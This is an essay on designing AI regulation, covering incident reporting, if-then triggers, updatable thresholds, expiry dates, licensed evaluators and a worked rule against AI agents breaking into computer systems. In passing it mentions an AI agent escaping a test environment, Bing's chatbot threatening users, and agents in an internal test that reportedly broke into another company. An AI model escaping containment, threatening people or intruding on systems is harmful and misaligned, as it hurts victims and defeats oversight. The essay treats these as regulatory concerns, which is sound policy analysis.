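Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. They start with two ways to get information from companies. Transparency requirements make companies publish documents that outsiders can examine, while reporting requirements make them send more sensitive details to the government in confidence. Neither has to be burdensome. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

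These measures address officials' ignorance, but they work badly if nobody can check what companies disclose. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of the changes developers make to models after release, finds that some companies publish a lot of documentation but use their contracts to restrict outside tests. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports linked the decision to OpenAI's performance tests. The study proposes requiring a new disclosure whenever a released model changes by more than a set amount. It predicts that companies will resist because they would face more audits and have less freedom to update their products.

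Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer may later read the document aloud in court. Casper and colleagues therefore propose making such records compulsory. This idea is part of the reasoning behind their list of 15 process measures, which also includes registering models and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a public testing institute.

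Incident reports help officials learn from failures that stop short of disaster. Without them, the public depends largely on the press. The OECD's incident monitor collects cases from news stories, and Perset and colleagues acknowledge that this probably gives an incomplete and unrepresentative picture. If an AI agent escaped a test environment, the monitor would not include the case until the press reported it. Compulsory reporting would give a fuller picture, provided that the law covers near misses and companies notice them.

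Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where a company notices a problem and says nothing. California's SB 53 added protection only for employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who warn the government of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. That would be an improvement, because dangerous conduct can be legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Claude Mythos without warning. But protecting whistleblowers achieves little if the officials they warn don't understand the danger.

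All of these measures therefore depend on public technical staff. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably finish too late. They want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on such preparation, since even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify it. But the same argument would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping, and political capital spent on one bill isn't available for the next.

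Government experts also help officials judge evidence from outside. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to support one policy, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the options. An agency without its own experts may struggle to tell them apart.

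### How much evidence should come before a rule?

People who agree about collecting evidence still disagree about how much a government needs before it restricts anything. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules to wait until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that nobody has the past data needed to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani proposed four milestones for evidence-based policy, including research on marginal risk and a blueprint of policies for different circumstances.

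Marginal risk is the right thing to ask about, since a chatbot that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. But Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. A good record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

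They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen researchers in Bommasani's group had industry ties their article didn't disclose. These two points are the weaker parts of the case. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels were right, so anyone who asked for more evidence now looks bad. The same request would have looked sensible before the United States put a warning label on saccharin. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

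The point about bias is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If companies control the evidence and have no duty to produce it, a government that waits for it may wait indefinitely. People who ask for more evidence should therefore say what would be enough and who would collect it. Casper and colleagues complain that the four milestones are too vague to tell when researchers have reached them. Still, a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances could become quite precise if legislators wrote it as if-then rules.

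### If-then rules

A legislature can pass an if-then rule now whose requirements apply only once a stated condition occurs. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes combining such triggers with sliding scales, under which duties grow as models become more powerful. He also proposes that legislators write different branches of a law for different futures. One branch would raise unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs, and another would improve sick leave if employment grew. Companies would know in advance what to expect. He considers AI developers' own if-then commitments promising but insufficient, because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

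Leicht's objections apply here: a vague trigger leaves companies unsure when the rules will apply, a developer can game a precise one, and legislators get little credit for a law that has yet to take effect. He thinks conditional rules work better on subjects that voters ignore, and voters no longer ignore AI.

Using several kinds of trigger makes a rule harder to game, because a developer might be able to lower a test score but would find it harder to hide a break-in at another company. Legislators can also combine conditional powers with duties that start at once, which gives them something to show voters. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, developers would have to publish reports from the beginning, but the government could suspend a model only in response to an imminent risk. The bill attracted sponsors from both parties, but Congress hasn't passed it, so this is evidence only that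 some politicians will sponsor a conditional rule.

### Thresholds that an agency can update

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it exaggerates how far the model fell below the threshold, but changing the threshold would still have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, also recommends thresholds that officials can readily update.

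Another option is to write future changes into the rule itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a few of the largest models. This keeps the burden off smaller companies. But models trained with less compute also improve, so a rising threshold could eventually exempt models as dangerous as those it first covered.

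An agency may also be slower than its supporters hope. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American agency would usually have to publish a new licensing threshold, invite comments and send any significant change to the White House for review. Emergency rules can skip some of these steps, but they give outsiders less chance to spot mistakes. The statute may also commit the agency to regulating the wrong thing. The EU's AI Office has considerable freedom to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, but it can't regulate companies instead of models. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

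### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date addresses lock-in by requiring a rule's supporters to assemble a majority to keep it. Without an expiry date, opponents of a poor rule have to assemble a majority to repeal it. The danger is that a good rule lapses because the legislature is deadlocked or busy.

The invented example used earlier to compare acting with waiting shows how serious that danger can be. It had a 30 per cent chance of a loss of 100 and a rule costing 10 per period. Suppose the rule expires after the first period, and legislators renew it with probability v if they need it. The expected cost is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (20v + 110(1 − v)), or 40 − 27v. A rule without an expiry date, which legislators repeal half the time when they don't need it, has an expected cost of 16.5. With these numbers, the expiry date is better only if renewal succeeds at least 87 per cent of the time,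 because letting a needed rule lapse adds 90 to the cost, while keeping a useless one adds 10.

This suggests putting expiry dates on expensive restrictions and leaving cheap reporting duties in place. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee a fresh review. Congress made its temporary ban on internet access taxes permanent after 18 years.

A scheduled review is safer because the rule stays in force if nobody acts, but that also makes the review easier to ignore. Events can also trigger a review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes an aviation standard for software tools that sets out which changes require a new approval. The company seeking approval has to prove that a change doesn't matter. The paper proposes that AI rules state the conditions under which they stop being valid. According to the paper, none currently do so properly. The EU's AI Act requires periodic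 reviews, but a review schedule doesn't specify which developments would make the rule obsolete.

A review also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write in The Regulatory Review that regulation always results from political give-and-take, and that some rules change simply because the political climate does. Legislators can limit this by deciding in advance which questions a review must answer and which data it must publish, but a later majority can still ignore the answers.

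### Who pays the evaluator?

Governments that lack experts can license private evaluators to check whether companies meet a public standard. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom discuss a version called "regulatory markets" on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman, 2026). Evaluators compete for business, which should encourage them to find better and cheaper tests. Support for outside audits crosses party lines. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that former AI advisers to Trump and Biden jointly called on Congress to require such audits, though the Biden adviser also advises Anthropic.

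The main criticism is that competition among evaluators could lower standards, because companies that choose and pay their evaluators will prefer lenient ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract is worth $5 million a year and a strict evaluator has a 40 per cent chance of losing it. Being strict then has an expected cost of $2 million. If public staff repeat one evaluation in twenty, and any evaluator they catch being lenient loses a licence worth $20 million, being lenient has an expected cost of only $1 million. If they repeat one in five, that cost rises to $4 million, and the evaluator is better off being strict. This assumes that a repeated test always exposes a lenient evaluator, so public experts would have to be at least as good as private ones.

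A simpler solution is for an agency to assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. That removes a company's influence over who examines it, but evaluators may try to please the agency instead, and a president hostile to a particular company could exploit this.

### Industry power and executive power

Callander worries that the AI industry will become too strong for any government to correct the rules that govern it. One of his remedies is to put a dedicated agency in charge of regulating AI before that happens. Opponents in Congress would then need a new law to take away the agency's powers, which usually requires 60 votes in the Senate. He asks how different American finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after. A more modest version is to make one existing agency responsible for AI,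 so that companies can't choose the most lenient regulator.

He acknowledges that the industry could capture such an agency, and thinks legislators should choose carefully whether lawyers, economists or engineers run it. A president could also weaken such an agency. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the finance bureau's staff without waiting for Congress to abolish it. Representative Lori Trahan wants AI oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). But her FRONTIER Act gives the main powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at will.

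Callander's other remedy is to shape the market so that the sources of political power are spread across different firms. The companies with the most money could be separate from those with many employees and a message that appeals to the public. Regulators might encourage this separation by choosing whether to regulate the models or the applications built on them. He hopes that divided companies would lobby against each other and reveal what they know.

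This remedy looks less reliable. His own example of cryptocurrency suggests that money can be enough without many jobs, and separate companies can still ally against regulation. The hope that rivalry will produce honest information is also hard to reconcile with his model with Li, in which more competition leaves the regulator worse informed.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears the government more than the industry and argues that an official with wide discretion to block AI models will use that power against companies the administration dislikes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Tom's Hardware, the government had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

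In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the models for everyone, as the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) explains. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release too, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government cited national security, and its concerns may have been genuine, but without a public standard outsiders can't tell whether such an order is justified or vindictive.

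Cato would allow a shutdown only above a clear threshold of harm, such as the one in Anthropic's draft bill. A single named agency would have to prove its case to a judge, with a faster procedure for emergencies. This proposal conflicts with the case for flexible thresholds, because officials who can quickly update a threshold can also quickly aim it at a particular company. Placing the burden of proof on the government also reverses aviation's approach, in which the applicant has to prove its case.

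The two burdens of proof can coexist if they apply to different decisions. A developer that wants to skip a test could be required to show that its latest change doesn't matter, which is fairly easy. A government that wants to stop a model for months could be required to prove the danger to a judge. Similarly, an agency could update the tests, while only the legislature could change the consequences of failing them.

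### A worked rule

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI agents from breaking into computer systems. It could combine several of these designs in one rule, as in the following invented example.

| Part | Provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A large developer's model completes at least half of a secret set of hacking tasks, or its agents enter an outside system without permission |
| Duty | All large developers report break-ins within 72 hours. After a trigger, the developer also monitors every run in which the model uses tools, and waits up to 45 days before releasing it widely |
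| Evaluator | An agency assigns a licensed evaluator and pays it from a levy on large developers. Public staff repeat one evaluation in five |
| Review date | Every 18 months, and within 60 days of a serious break-in |
| Repeal condition | The waiting period ends after three years unless the legislature renews it, or earlier if evaluations of 20 models in a row find no serious flaw that the developer had missed. Monitoring and reporting continue until the legislature repeals them |

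In the first case, the alarm is false. A model completes 55 per cent of the tasks, but only because similar ones had appeared in its training data. The waiting period begins, though the developer can still release the model to a small group, much as in the economists' trial releases. The evaluator repeats the test with new tasks, the score falls to 30 per cent, and the agency lets the release go ahead on day 20. If the agency had done nothing, the wait would have ended on day 45, and extending it would have required a judge's approval. At the next review, the agency replaces the old tasks.

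The whole rule might also be a response to a false alarm, in which case the repeal condition should end the waiting period. But 20 clean results would be limited evidence of that, because even if 14 per cent of models had a serious flaw of this kind, evaluators would have about a one in twenty chance of finding none in 20 models (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the legislature required 60 clean results, the same chance would apply when only 5 per cent of models had the flaw, but a useless waiting period would last about three times as long, or until it expired.

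Now suppose the tests miss a danger. A model completes only 30 per cent of the tasks alone, so no waiting period applies. Several hundred copies then work together during an internal test and break into another company, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. The developer must report this within 72 hours, and the break-in triggers the other duties without a new law. Within 60 days the agency reviews the rule and adds a test in which many agents cooperate. If the developer doesn't notice the break-in, the victim or an employee may still report it.

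The rule doesn't protect the first victim. That may be acceptable for a break-in, which a company can usually recover from, but the first sign of an engineered pathogen could be the pandemic itself. A rule for that danger couldn't use an incident as its backup trigger, so it would need a much lower test threshold, and the legislature would have to accept more false alarms.
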